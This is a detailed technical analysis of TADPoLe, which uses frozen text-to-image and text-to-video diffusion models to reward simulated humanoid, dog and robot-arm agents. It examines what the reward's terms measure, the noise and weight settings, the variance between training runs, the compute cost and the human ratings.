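How often the direction is right depends on where the frame comes from. The same noisy frame could have come from many different original pictures, each with different noise added. The best possible denoiser predicts the average of these noises. Its conditional prediction c is the average over pictures with the caption, and its unconditional prediction u is the average over all pictures.

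If the frame comes from the pictures that carry the caption, e equals c on average. Then e − u averages to d, and the naturalness term averages to 2|d|² − |d|² = +|d|². If the frame comes from all pictures, regardless of the prompt, e equals u on average. Then the dot product averages to zero, and the naturalness term averages to −|d|². The alignment term is +|d|² in both cases.

Only the naturalness term changes sign between frames that fit the prompt and frames picked at random. For a gap of a given size, the weighted sum is 2,200 |d|² for the fitting frame and 1,800 |d|² for the random one, a difference of about a fifth. Any further difference depends on whether frames that fit the prompt also produce larger gaps.

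### The gap vanishes at the best match

For an ideal generator, the gap c − u is the gradient behind classifier-free guidance, scaled by −√(1−a), where a shrinks as the noise level rises. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) derives this from Bayes' rule. With z for the noisy frame and y for the prompt, squaring the gap gives

alignment = (1 − a) · |∇ log p(y | z)|²

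The alignment term is therefore proportional to the squared slope of the log-probability that the prompt describes the noisy frame. The slope is zero at the maximum, where no small change to the frame could make it fit the prompt better, and also wherever the log-probability is flat at a lower value.

A simple case shows how this happens. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves that the ideal unconditional estimate is the average of the conditional estimates for all possible captions, each weighted by its probability given the noisy picture. Suppose the only captions are "a person kneeling" and "a person standing". Let p be the probability of "kneeling" given the noisy frame, c the prediction for "kneeling" and c′ the prediction for "standing". Then

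u = p c + (1 − p) c′

d = c − u = (1 − p)(c − c′)

As the noisy frame becomes more recognisable as a kneeling person, p approaches 1 and the gap approaches zero, because the network no longer needs the caption. The table shows this for c and c′ that are 0.02 apart. The frames remain recognisable when there is little noise, but a lot of noise makes both captions equally probable for either frame.

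| Frame | p | Alignment | Average naturalness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, little noise | 0.9 | 0.000004 | +0.000004 | 0.01 |
| Standing, little noise | 0.1 | 0.000324 | −0.000396 | 0.42 |
| Kneeling, much noise | 0.5 | 0.000100 | +0.000100 | 0.20 |
| Standing, much noise | 0.5 | 0.000100 | −0.000300 | 0.12 |

With little noise, the reward for "a person kneeling" strongly favours the standing frame. The naturalness term correctly favours the kneeling frame, but its weight is too small to offset the alignment term. With a lot of noise, the alignment term is the same for both frames, and the naturalness term alone puts the kneeling frame ahead.

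Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about low noise without this algebra. They argue that a frame matching the prompt is already close to the kind of picture described, so the unconditional prediction also leads back to that kind of picture. With too little noise, the reward may therefore "decrease as cross-modal alignment increases". For this reason, they favor a noise level near the middle of the scale, where the frame still has some structure but the network can't easily restore it without the prompt.

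The evidence is two graphs of the reward against the noise level. One compares two prompts for the same image, and the other compares two images for the same prompt. The matching pair scores substantially higher at middle noise levels, but the rewards are close together at low and high noise. Two graphs are too few to show how often the mismatched pair scores higher.

In the middle of the scale, the real generator's reward clearly favoured the matching pairs. This is puzzling because, in the two-caption case, an ideal generator never gives the kneeling frame a larger alignment term than the standing frame at any noise level. The ARO tests by Kong and colleagues, which used the same generator as TADPoLe, also suggest that the gap carries useful information. For captions about attributes, the caption with the largest gap was the true one in 72.0 per cent of cases, against 50 for guessing. On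 two tests with five captions per photograph, it was the true one in 40.1 and 49.3 per cent of cases, against 20 for guessing. However, these tests compare captions for one picture rather than pictures for one caption.

One possible explanation is that real captions are far more varied. "A person kneeling" is one of a vast number, so p may stay small even for a kneeling frame once enough noise is added. The factor 1 − p is then close to 1 for every frame, and the gap depends on how far the prompt moves the prediction in each case. The network also learns from pictures with their own captions, so it rarely sees "a person kneeling" paired with a picture of something else. If it responds to a mismatch by largely ignoring the prompt, the gap will be small, as Luo and colleagues hypothesise. Their argument for the alignment term thus depends on how trained networks happen to behave, which the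 mathematics of an ideal generator doesn't guarantee.

Some of their own pictures suggest otherwise. They took frames of the simulated dog, added noise at level 500, and had Stable Diffusion denoise them with the prompt "a dog walking". When the dog was walking, the generator restored the frames fairly accurately. When the dog had collapsed on the floor, the generator produced dogs that were standing or walking. The conditional prediction therefore matches the collapsed dog poorly, as the naturalness term requires. But the prompt also influenced the output here even though it didn't fit the frame. If the unconditional prediction stays closer to the collapsed dog, the gap between the two predictions will be large, and the alignment term will reward the failure. The pictures come from many denoising steps and the reward from only one, so the pictures can't show which effect is stronger.

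### A large gap can come from the prompt alone

Researchers also use this gap to detect memorised prompts, for which an image generator produces nearly the same training picture whatever noise it starts from. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the length of c − u for 500 memorised prompts and 2,000 others in an early version of Stable Diffusion. They generated one image per prompt and used only the first denoising step. In a randomly chosen pair of one memorised and one ordinary prompt, the memorised prompt has the larger gap 96 per cent of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, the test detects 76 per cent of memorised ones.

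At the first step of generation, the network's input is pure noise, so there is no picture for the prompt to fit. The gap is already large at this step, and it reflects how strongly the words steer the prediction. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) applies the same measure to a generator of chest X-rays and also interprets a higher value as stronger memorisation.

This does limited harm to an agent, because the prompt stays the same throughout training. If a strong prompt raised the gap equally for every frame, the same frame would still score highest. But rewards for different prompts would not be comparable. An agent that earns 0.6 per step for one prompt hasn't necessarily matched its prompt better than an agent that earns 0.4 for another.

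The prompt also contains more than the behaviour. TADPoLe compares "a person kneeling" with no text, so the difference includes whatever "a person" contributes. Kong and colleagues measured how much a single word adds by comparing predictions for a caption with and without it. For one photograph of a woman in a hospital, removing the word "bed" had almost no effect, because the rest of the caption already suggested a bed. Abstract words, which here include verbs, adjectives and prepositions, added almost nothing beyond the rest of the caption in most cases, though they carried more information on their own.

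If "kneeling" behaves like those verbs, much of the alignment term may measure whether the frame shows a person. The TADPoLe formula compares the prompt with an empty prompt; comparing it with "a person" instead would isolate the verb. Luo and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that for some prompts the agent could learn to stay still because the reward depends more on the noun than on the rest of the phrase.

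### Does the naturalness term measure naturalness?

The naturalness term, averaged over noise and summed over all noise levels, estimates the pointwise mutual information between the frame and the prompt. This measures how well the frame fits the prompt, which is what one would expect an alignment term to measure.

The unconditional error |u − e|² is the closest thing to naturalness in the formula. A small value suggests that the frame is an ordinary picture, easy to restore without any text. But the formula adds this error, so a frame that is harder to restore without the prompt scores higher if the error with the prompt stays the same.

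For example, suppose an ordinary kneeling pose has an error of 0.100 without the prompt and 0.090 with it, while a contorted kneeling pose has errors of 0.140 and 0.125. The contorted pose is less probable with or without the prompt, but its naturalness term is higher (0.015 compared with 0.010) because the prompt reduces its error more. Rewarding a small |c − e|² alone, as the paper's first reason suggests, would have favoured the ordinary pose.

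Rewarding low conditional error alone favours plain pictures. The subtraction removes this bias, but it also removes most of the information about how plausible the frame is in general.

The alignment term may still reward some naturalness through the prompt. Most photographs captioned "a person walking" show an ordinary stride, so an ordinary stride is probably easier to recognise as walking than a sideways shuffle. If so, behaviour that fits the prompt better would also be more natural. The term wouldn't penalise oddities unrelated to the prompt. If a kneeling humanoid twists its neck, and the twist is equally hard to restore with and without the words "a person kneeling", both errors rise by the same amount and the term doesn't change.

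In their 2025 follow-up on adapting video generators, Luo and colleagues keep both formulas. They describe the reward as measuring how likely the generator would be to reconstruct the agent's video given the prompt. That description fits the conditional error, which is one half of the naturalness term, but it fits the alignment term poorly, because |c − u|² doesn't use the true noise and so would be the same whether the reconstruction succeeded or failed.

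The follow-up also shows how much of a reconstruction can come from the prompt. At noise level 700, the frames of a robot arm looked almost like pure noise to the eye. Given the prompt "a robot arm pushing a button", an adapted generator still restored a scene with a button, although the videos used to adapt it had included no button. An accurate restoration of such a frame is evidence that the frame fits the words, but much weaker evidence that the movement looks natural.

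The alignment term measures how much the prompt changes the prediction, so a frame can score well on it even if the prompt makes the prediction worse. A frame can score well on the naturalness term only if the prompt improves the prediction. More accurate names would be "prompt influence" for the alignment term and "prompt benefit" for the naturalness term.

### What people thought of the results

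A reward may produce natural behaviour even if neither of its terms measures naturalness directly. Luo and colleagues tested this with 25 paid, anonymous participants from the platform Prolific. Each participant saw one video per trained method. They first judged whether the behaviour matched the prompt and then chose the more natural of two videos, one from TADPoLe and one from a baseline.

Both baselines reward an agent with a contrastive model instead of a generator. For poses, the baseline was VLM-RM, which uses CLIP to compare each frame with the prompt. For walking, Luo and colleagues tested Video-TADPoLe against ViCLIP-RM, a version of VLM-RM they built to compare video clips with the prompt.

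| Prompt | Found TADPoLe more natural | Found that TADPoLe matched the prompt | Found that the baseline matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog standing" | 87.5% | 84% | 16% |
| "a person kneeling" | 70.8% | 64% | 48% |
| "a person in lotus position" | 62.5% | 60% | 52% |
| "a person doing splits" | 62.5% | 84% | 64% |
| "a person walking" | 84.0% | majority | majority |
| "a dog walking" | 76.0% | majority | minority |

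TADPoLe won every comparison, but not always by a convincing margin. The percentages for the four poses fit 24 answers better than 25, so 62.5 per cent probably means 15 people out of 24. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. The results for the standing dog and the walking humanoid are much harder to explain by chance.

The study can't separate natural behaviour from success at the task. The strongest preference was for the standing dog, but only 16 per cent of participants thought the baseline's dog was standing at all. Participants may have chosen the other dog as more natural simply because it did what the prompt asked. The same may be true of the walking dog, since the baseline's dog held a pose instead of walking.

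The walking humanoid is the best evidence that naturalness had a separate effect. Most participants accepted both videos as walking, but 84 per cent found Video-TADPoLe's more natural. The baseline's humanoid stepped sideways with its body tilted. Even here the two agents differed in skill, with average returns of about 146 and 26 on the benchmark's own walking reward, so participants may have been judging how well each one walked.

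Participants also saw one video per method, so they judged a single trained agent for each, and the noise in TADPoLe's reward can lead to different behaviour from one training run to the next. They chose which of two videos looked more natural, so a high percentage doesn't mean that the winner would pass for a real person or dog.

The answers also don't show whether the naturalness term was responsible. The two methods differ in their whole reward and in the model behind it, so a preference for TADPoLe could come from the alignment term or from the generator's training pictures. Luo and colleagues tried five pairs of weights on standing and walking, none of which set the naturalness weight to zero. A direct test would compare two agents trained with the same generator and prompt, one with the naturalness term and one without it.

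## How are the scores turned into a reward an agent can learn from?

The two formulas don't specify how much noise to add to each frame, how to scale the raw numbers into a range the learning algorithm can handle, or how much weight to give each term. These choices can determine whether the humanoid learns to walk or earns almost no reward.

### How much noise to add

For poses, Luo and colleagues draw the noise level at random between 400 and 500 at every step. Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, a frame keeps about 65 per cent of its original strength at level 400 and about 53 per cent at level 500. The humanoid's outline probably survives, but finer detail is lost.

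With too little noise, the network can restore the frame without help from the prompt. With too much, Luo and colleagues expect the two predictions to coincide, because the network has to fill in the general structure of a picture whatever the prompt. That explanation may be too simple, since Wen and colleagues found that some prompts change the prediction a lot even when the input is pure noise. Either way, once the noise has erased the frame, the gap between the predictions can't be used to tell a kneeling humanoid from a fallen one.

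The evidence for this range is the pair of graphs described earlier and the fact that both the humanoid and the dog learned poses with it. The range is therefore workable, though not necessarily the best. It also fits a result from Li and colleagues, whose pet classifier was most accurate at around level 500 when it used a single level.

The noise range may not suit other environments. Luo and colleagues write that they reused the pose set-up without modification for the Meta-World robot arm. But the example command for the arm in the published code, brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*, sets a base noise level of 500, rather than the 400 used for poses. Anyone repeating the robot-arm experiments would have to try both.

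### Compressing the numbers

The symlog function, ln(1 + x) for positive x, hardly changes small values of the weighted terms but greatly shrinks large ones. It turns 0.1 into 0.095, 1 into 0.69, 10 into 2.4 and 100 into 4.6.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced symlog in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) because they wanted one learning algorithm to handle more than 150 tasks whose rewards differ widely in size. In their basic version, a network learns to predict the symlog of a quantity, and the program applies the inverse function to return the prediction to the original scale. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) still uses symlog this way to predict returns. The compression makes prediction easier without changing the agent's goal.

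In TADPoLe, by contrast, the compressed value is itself the reward and is never converted back. This changes which behaviour is best. Suppose one agent holds a pose with a mean squared gap of 0.0009 in every frame, while another alternates between gaps of 0 and 0.0018. With an alignment weight of 2,000 and no symlog, both would average 1.8 per step from the alignment term. With symlog, the steady agent averages 1.03 and the alternating one 0.76. This preference for steadiness is useful for a prompt like "a person kneeling". Symlog also limits the effect of extreme scores, since a gap ten times the usual size produces less than three times the usual reward.

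Symlog also changes the balance between the terms, because it compresses the alignment term more, as that term has the larger weight. If both terms equal 0.0009 before weighting, a small increase in alignment raises the reward about four times as much as the same increase in naturalness, although the weights differ by a factor of ten. When a term's value x is very large, ln(1 + w·x) is close to ln w + ln x, so the weight w only adds a constant. The weights therefore affect both how much each term counts and where compression begins.

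Luo and colleagues compared symlog with two alternatives on the walking humanoid. Each figure is the average ground-truth return over three seeds (training runs that differ only in their random choices). The maximum return is 300.

| Treatment of the terms | Walking return |
|---|---|
| Symlog | 226.29 |
| Standardisation | 134.66 |
| Direct scaling | 4.58 |

Direct scaling uses the weighted terms without the logarithm. Multiplying every reward by the same constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it does affect learning here because Luo and colleagues kept TD-MPC's default settings. To choose an action, TD-MPC compares 512 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 64, and gives those with higher predicted returns exponentially more influence. If the rewards are too large, it relies almost entirely on the top-ranked sequence, and if they are too small, it weights all 64 nearly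 equally. Direct scaling might therefore have done better with another constant, but a user with no ground-truth reward would have trouble finding it.

Standardisation subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. If the program updates these two numbers during training, the reward for the same frame changes as the agent improves. Hafner and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid normalising prediction targets with running statistics. They also warn that dividing by a standard deviation near zero greatly magnifies rewards. TADPoLe could have a similar problem early in training, when every frame is about equally bad and most of the variation in reward comes from the added noise.

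The advantage of symlog over standardisation is less certain than it looks from the table. In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues report an average of 145.60 for the walking humanoid over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 48.20. That is 81 points below the three-seed average for the same method, and the gap between symlog and standardisation is only 92 points. The three runs can't have been among the five, because the other two would then have to average about 25, making the standard deviation at least 99. The failure of direct scaling is much too large to be explained by this kind of variation between sets of runs.

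### How much each term should count

Luo and colleagues first looked for weights that kept the reward roughly between 0 and 1 at each step. On Meta-World, this range also means that the success signal, which adds 2 when the arm completes its task, outweighs a typical score from the generator. They then trained humanoids with five pairs of weights and measured the ground-truth return.

The table below adds one column to their results. As shown in the previous section, the naturalness term subtracts the squared gap that the alignment term rewards. If we ignore symlog, the net weight on the gap is the alignment weight minus the naturalness weight.

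| Alignment weight | Naturalness weight | Net weight on the gap | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | −1,800 | 249.82 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | 240.05 | 121.20 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 218.22 | 90.20 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 195.87 | 152.32 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 262.22 | 226.29 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the alignment term plays a crucial role, and the walking results in the table support this. With the naturalness weight at 2,000, raising the alignment weight from 200 to 1,000 turns a complete failure into a return of 121. With the alignment weight at 2,000, lowering the naturalness weight from 2,000 to 200 raises the return from 90 to 226.

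In the standing task, by contrast, the humanoid reaches about 250 even when naturalness has ten times the weight of alignment, the second-best result of the five. Apart from the effect of symlog, the formula in that run penalises a large gap, so the agent must be learning mainly from whether the prompt moves the prediction towards the true noise. This agrees with the argument that the naturalness term itself measures fit with the prompt. However, standing is a poor test of the weights, because VLM-RM, which has neither term, reaches 247.

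The walking agents learned from a video model at higher noise levels, while the standing agents learned from Stable Diffusion. The sweep therefore can't show whether alignment matters more for movement in general or only for that video model. It also can't show whether the naturalness term helps at all. For walking, the return rose each time the term's weight was lowered, and the lowest weight tried was 200, so an agent trained with a weight of zero might do even better.

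The chosen pair of weights scored highest on both tasks, but the highest of several noisy averages tends to be partly due to luck. The standing result held up in the main experiments, at 254.43 over five seeds. The walking result fell to 145.60, slightly below the 152.32 that the sweep recorded for weights of 2,000 and 1,000. The sweep is enough to rule out the pair that gave 2.72, but more runs might change the order of the others.

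### The same frame, a different reward

TADPoLe draws new noise and a new noise level every time it scores a frame. Even if the humanoid returns to exactly the same kneeling position, the corrupted frame is different, so both predictions change. The noise that the naturalness term compares them with also changes. In the earlier example with two noises, changing only the true noise moved the reward from 0.51 to 0.66.

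The learning algorithm, TD-MPC, stores each step with its reward in a memory of unlimited size and learns from the stored steps repeatedly, so a frame that got a high score by chance keeps that score. TD-MPC also replays steps more often when it predicted their outcomes badly. This tends to favor steps with chance high scores, which are hard to predict.

Over a whole episode, much of this randomness cancels out. Suppose each reward is typically off by 0.15, independently of the others. Over 300 steps, the total is then typically off by 0.15 × √300, or about 2.6, which is small compared with a total of perhaps 150. So the agent can compare two whole episodes fairly reliably, but two single movements only poorly. Early in training, a few misleading comparisons can steer it towards one behaviour, and from then on it mostly collects experience of that behaviour.

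Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on the same prompt can behave differently, and they name repeatedly sampling noise as a cause. For the walking humanoid, the standard deviation is 48.20, compared with 9.21 for agents trained on the ground-truth reward. For standing, it is 8.76, compared with 4.64.

The noise can't fully explain the variation. VLM-RM adds no noise to its frames, so it always gives the same frame the same score, yet its standing humanoids vary more than TADPoLe's, with a standard deviation of 16.90. Any reward that leaves much of the behaviour unspecified lets separate runs settle on different solutions.

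On some tasks the outcome is all or nothing. For opening a door in Meta-World, Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points over ten seeds, which is what you would get if four agents always opened the door and six never did. VLM-RM's result for pressing a button, 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 45.8, fits three successful agents and seven failures. Someone who trains a single agent on a new prompt can't conclude much about the prompt if the agent fails, and someone who trains several has to watch the results and choose among them.

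Scoring each frame with several draws of noise and averaging the results would reduce the random error. Four draws would halve it but take roughly four times the computation. Reusing one fixed set of noise for every frame would add no computation and would make the reward repeatable, but the agent might learn to exploit quirks of that draw. Luo and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

### What each reward costs to compute

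The hand-written reward for standing takes a few arithmetic operations, while TADPoLe's reward uses most of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The part that predicts the noise has 866 million, the part that processes the prompt has 340 million, and the encoder that compresses the frame has 34 million. TADPoLe doesn't use the decoder, which turns compressed images back into ordinary ones.

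Scoring a frame takes one pass through the encoder and two through the noise predictor, one with the prompt and one without. The prompt doesn't change, so its text needs encoding only once per training run. Scoring takes far less compute than generating a picture, which requires many successive denoising passes, and the program never has to calculate updates to the generator's weights.

The reward takes a lot of compute because it is calculated at every step. Luo and colleagues train the humanoid and the dog for 2 million steps, or about 6,700 episodes, and the robot arm for 700,000 steps. Scoring each of 2 million steps once takes 4 million passes through the noise predictor, and every tenth of a second spent on a reward would add 2.3 days to the run. All the experiments ran on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017, so a small laboratory could manage an individual run.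 A sweep would be harder to manage, since testing five pairs of weights on two tasks with three seeds each would take 30 runs and 60 million steps.

Video models need more compute. The one in the TADPoLe paper has about 1.5 billion parameters, and it scores overlapping runs of frames. If each run is eight frames long and a new one begins at every step, each frame passes through the network eight times for each of the two predictions. Luo and colleagues, in their 2025 follow-up on adapting video generators, start a new run only every fourth step, which reduces the passes per prediction from eight to two.

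### How much outside knowledge the tuning used

Luo and colleagues used ground-truth rewards to choose the weights, and they also used the ground-truth walking reward to compare symlog with its alternatives. For walking, they tried four context windows (the number of frames the model evaluates together) and reported the best for each task.

They made few such choices, and these can't have taught the agent how to kneel, because picking one of five pairs of weights gives no information about where a knee should go. It does reveal whether a given formula works with this generator and learning algorithm, and the walking return of 2.72 shows how much that can matter.

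Luo and colleagues argue that the same weights can be used across tasks because the generator stays the same and produces rewards on a similar scale. The weights found on the humanoid also worked for the dog. The results on poses support the argument, since nobody tuned the weights for kneeling or for the standing dog. The argument is weaker for a new generator, or for a prompt that changes the predictions unusually strongly.

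The 2025 follow-up had to find settings for several adapted generators, and training agents with every combination would have been expensive. Luo and colleagues instead used a procedure they call policy discrimination:

1. For each environment, take one video of expert behaviour and one of poor behaviour, with others in between if they are available.
2. Choose a context window, a stride (how far the window moves each time) and a noise level.
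3. Compute the reward for each video, using the prompt that describes the task.
4. Look for settings that give the expert video the higher reward, and train agents with those.

This needs no trained agent or hand-written reward, but it does need a demonstration, meaning a recording of the task done well. Someone has to obtain that recording, even though the agent never sees it. A poor video is easy to get from an untrained agent. An expert video may require a scripted controller or an agent already trained on a hand-written reward, both of which the generator was supposed to replace.

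Two videos are also a weak test. A setting that ranked videos at random would pass half the time, so a search over many settings will accept some useless ones. Even a setting that correctly prefers a walking dog to a collapsed one may give a still higher reward to an odd posture that appears in neither video.

The follow-up's results show that the procedure doesn't guarantee a useful reward. One of its adapted generators combines the video model's predictions with those of a small model trained on recordings from the environment. Policy discrimination selected a noise level of 700 for it. The humanoid trained with this generator achieved a walking return of 1.8, and the dog 11.3. The generator may be at fault rather than the settings, but the two videos weren't enough to reveal the problem beforehand.

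The selected noise levels also varied with the generator and the body, so a user can't simply copy a level from one body to another. For a generator adapted with still pictures, the procedure chose 500 for the humanoid and 600 for the dog. For another generator, these levels were reversed.

Luo and colleagues reply that the search is needed only once per environment, because they have reused the settings for new prompts in the same environment "without issue". If so, one recording of a walking dog would be enough to set up rewards for jumping, sitting and anything else a dog might do, and the work of the search would be spread over many behaviours. They did train a dog to jump with a generator adapted only to videos of walking. But their claim rests on practical experience rather than on a comparison of reused settings with settings chosen afresh for each prompt.

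For poses, it may be possible to check settings without a recording of skilled behaviour. Someone can set the joint angles by hand in a simulator, render a kneeling figure and a fallen one, and compare their scores. This takes some manual work for each pose, but much less than writing a reward. The method doesn't work for walking, because a convincing example requires a body that can already walk.

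## Can a video model teach movement that single frames cannot?

A single frame can show whether a humanoid is kneeling, but not whether it is walking. If one leg is in front of the other, the humanoid could be walking briskly, walking slowly or holding still in mid-step. The frame can't show which, because speed is a change of position over time. It often doesn't show direction either, since a humanoid facing one way could be moving forwards, backwards or sideways.

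Scoring frames one at a time also makes their order irrelevant. An episode's total is a sum of separate scores, so apart from discounting and the random noise, it would be the same if the frames were reversed or shuffled. An agent could do best by holding the single pose that best fits "a person walking" for all 300 steps, which would be the right solution for kneeling but not for walking.

Luo and colleagues therefore developed Video-TADPoLe, which scores short runs of frames with a text-to-video model.

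### How one action gets its score

Video-TADPoLe uses AnimateDiff, which adds a motion module to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The module was trained on a large collection of captioned videos. Video-TADPoLe adds separate noise to each frame in a consecutive run, then has AnimateDiff predict the noise in all of them together, once with the prompt and once without. AnimateDiff outputs a prediction for each frame, so the program can calculate an alignment term and a naturalness term per frame with the same formulas as before. However, the prediction for one frame can now depend on the content of its neighbours.

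The context window is the length of the run. With a window of four, most frames belong to four runs. Suppose action 10 produces frame 11. The table lists every run that contains frame 11, with invented scores.

| Frames in the run | Place of frame 11 | Score of frame 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10, 11 | last | 0.40 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | third | 0.50 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | second | 0.60 |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | first | 0.50 |

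Each score already includes the weights and symlog. The reward for action 10 is the average of these scores, 0.50. The other frames' scores count towards the actions that produced those frames, so the program needs to evaluate each run only once. Luo and colleagues want a frame to fit the prompt whether it comes at the start of a movement, at the end or anywhere in between.

The reward for action 10 therefore depends on seven frames, from 8 to 14. Actions 11, 12 and 13 help determine what the last three show, so if the agent takes a good step and then trips, the good step loses part of its reward. With a window of eight, the reward depends on 15 frames, seven of which come after the action's own frame.

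AnimateDiff also doesn't receive the time between frames or a target speed, so it can at most detect how far the body moves from one frame to the next. A slow walk with widely spaced frames can look the same as a fast walk with closely spaced ones. The reward may favour visible progress over standing still, but it can't specify a speed such as 1 metre per second.

### Why a run of frames needs more noise

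Luo and colleagues used noise levels between 400 and 500 for single frames. They used higher levels, 500 to 600, for walking because neighbouring frames can reveal what the noise hides in any one frame. Each frame gets its own noise, so a patch that is badly corrupted in one frame may be fairly clear in the next.

In the extreme case, the humanoid stands perfectly still for four frames, so the noisy versions contain the same picture with different noise. Averaging them keeps the picture and halves the noise. At noise levels 500 to 600, a network that combined the frames this way would have about as much information as it would get from a single frame at levels 300 to 400. The gain is smaller when the body moves, because its outline shifts between frames, but much of the background stays the same.

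Like adding too little noise to a single frame, the leak lets the network denoise without using the prompt. Adding more noise makes the network rely on the prompt and on what it has learned about movement.

Luo and colleagues found that Video-TADPoLe did better in the higher range, and they support their explanation with pictures. They corrupted a video of the simulated dog at level 700 and had both generators restore it. AnimateDiff, which worked on several frames together, stayed closer to the original than Stable Diffusion, which worked on one frame at a time. Leakage would produce this result, but so would better knowledge of how dogs move, and the pictures don't distinguish between them.

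### The search over windows

Luo and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best one for each task, which was four frames for the dog. Agents consistently did worse with eight frames. They learned a coherent movement and repeated it, but their pose matched the prompt less well.

Leakage may be part of the reason, since eight copies of a still frame would reduce the noise to about a third. Another possible reason is that a longer window spreads each reward over more actions, which makes it harder to learn which were good. Eight frames can still work with other generators. Luo and colleagues' 2025 follow-up used windows of eight for both walking tasks, and some of its adapted video models produced better walkers than the original AnimateDiff.

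The most informative result of the search would have been for a window of one, which applies AnimateDiff to single frames. Comparing it with longer windows would show how much the agent gains when the reward scores movement across frames. A window of four worked best for the dog, so single frames must have done worse there, but the size of the difference isn't reported. Reporting only the best of four settings also makes the method look slightly better than it is, particularly when results vary this much between runs.

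### How well the agents walked

The table gives the average return on the benchmark's own walking reward, out of a possible 300. Standard deviations, where given, are over five seeds.

| Source of the reward | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, a contrastive model adapted to robot videos | 0.65 | 16.86 |
| Text2Reward, code written by GPT-3.5 | 3.35 | 63.15 |
| ViCLIP-RM, a contrastive video model | 25.51 (± 40.45) | 14.67 (± 9.84) |
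| Video-TADPoLe | 145.60 (± 48.20) | 60.20 (± 8.82) |
| Ground-truth reward | 275.06 (± 9.21) | 280.07 (± 3.07) |

Video-TADPoLe's humanoid reached 53 per cent of the return achieved with the ground-truth reward, and its dog reached 21 per cent. No other method using pictures or words came close on the humanoid. The large standard deviation for ViCLIP-RM suggests that most of its humanoids learned almost nothing. One run at about 100 and four at about 5 would give roughly the same mean and standard deviation.

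ViCLIP-RM is the most relevant comparison, because it also scores several frames together, in its case eight. But the humanoid trained with it stepped sideways and the dog held one pose, as one would expect from a model that scores single frames. Scoring several frames together evidently doesn't guarantee that the reward depends on movement. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Luo and colleagues searched over four windows for their own method but used the eight frames that ViCLIP's developers recommend.

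The human raters accepted every Video-TADPoLe agent as walking, as well as both agents trained with the ground-truth reward. They accepted every ViCLIP-RM agent except the dog, and rejected both agents trained with LIV and both trained with code from GPT-3.5.

Most raters didn't think the GPT-3.5 dog was walking. This is surprising, because its return was slightly higher than that of the Video-TADPoLe dog, and its reward code had direct access to the dog's speed, direction and joint positions. Luo and colleagues describe their Video-TADPoLe dog more cautiously than the raters did, saying it appears to make stepping motions instead of remaining stationary. A return of about 60 is therefore weak evidence of walking. The benchmark also rewards an upright body, so an agent can earn some return without moving anywhere.

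### Is the ground-truth reward a fair measure?

Luo and colleagues argue that this measure disadvantages any reward computed from images. The benchmark's own reward applies thresholds to sensor readings such as speed, and an agent trained on images and words cannot discover those thresholds. It might walk convincingly at half the target speed and lose much of the return.

This is a sound objection to treating 275 as the score for perfect obedience to "a person walking", since the prompt doesn't mention 1 metre per second, but it explains less of the gap than it might seem to. The same kind of judge, without access to sensors, scored both the humanoid and the dog, yet the humanoid reached about half of the ground-truth agent's return and the dog about a fifth. Missing sensors alone can't account for that difference. In the 2025 follow-up, a generator adapted with still pictures nearly doubled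 the dog's return, to 117.9, and it too worked only from rendered frames. Much of the dog's shortfall must therefore have come from the particular judge or its settings.

The objection also doesn't affect comparisons between methods that lack a speed sensor. ViCLIP-RM had none either, so the humanoid's 120-point lead over it is a fair result.

Luo and colleagues also plotted the generator's reward against the ground-truth reward during training and found a positive correlation, which shows that the generator's reward was not leading the agent away from walking. But a correlation over a whole training run mostly reflects the agent's improvement from lying on the ground to moving about. It is weak evidence that the generator can distinguish an adequate walk from a good one, and the remaining points come from that difference.

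### Where single frames did better

It is unclear from the walking experiments whether AnimateDiff's success came from its motion module or from something else about the model. Vélez, Polanía and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison outside reinforcement learning in *From Image to Video*. They trained the same architecture once to generate images and once to generate videos, then tested how useful each network's internal features were for other tasks. The video version consistently did better, including at recognising actions and tracking, though its lead varied widely between tasks. Training on video therefore gives a network usable information about movement. However, these tests used internal features, and a network's noise predictions may not reflect everything those features contain.

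On robot-arm tasks, scoring sequences of frames seems to have worked less well than scoring single frames. The follow-up used unmodified AnimateDiff on nine Meta-World tasks and reported an average success rate of 39.8 per cent. In the original experiments, Stable Diffusion scored single frames and averaged 56.2 per cent on the same nine tasks. Stable Diffusion opened the door in 40 per cent of attempts, while AnimateDiff never opened it. The studies differ in their prompts, noise levels and number of seeds (three for AnimateDiff and ten for Stable Diffusion), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

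The direction makes sense because most of these tasks have a visible end state. An open door looks open in a still picture, and the path the arm took to open it hardly matters. A video model should help mainly when the movement itself is the task.

### Would a newer video generator help?

Video generators have improved a lot since AnimateDiff came out in 2023. A better generator would presumably give a better reward, but hardly anyone has tested this with an agent.

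In the closest test, Luo and colleagues' 2025 follow-up replaced AnimateDiff with AnimateLCM, another frozen video model. The average success rate on the nine Meta-World tasks was 37.5 per cent with AnimateLCM and 39.8 per cent with AnimateDiff, but results on individual tasks differed widely. AnimateLCM's agents closed the window in 98.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 33.3 per cent for AnimateDiff's. They never opened the drawer or pressed the button, while AnimateDiff's agents succeeded at each a third of the time. Each task had three seeds, so a third means that a single run succeeded. AnimateLCM was designed to need less computation, so the swap is weak evidence about the effect of a much stronger generator.

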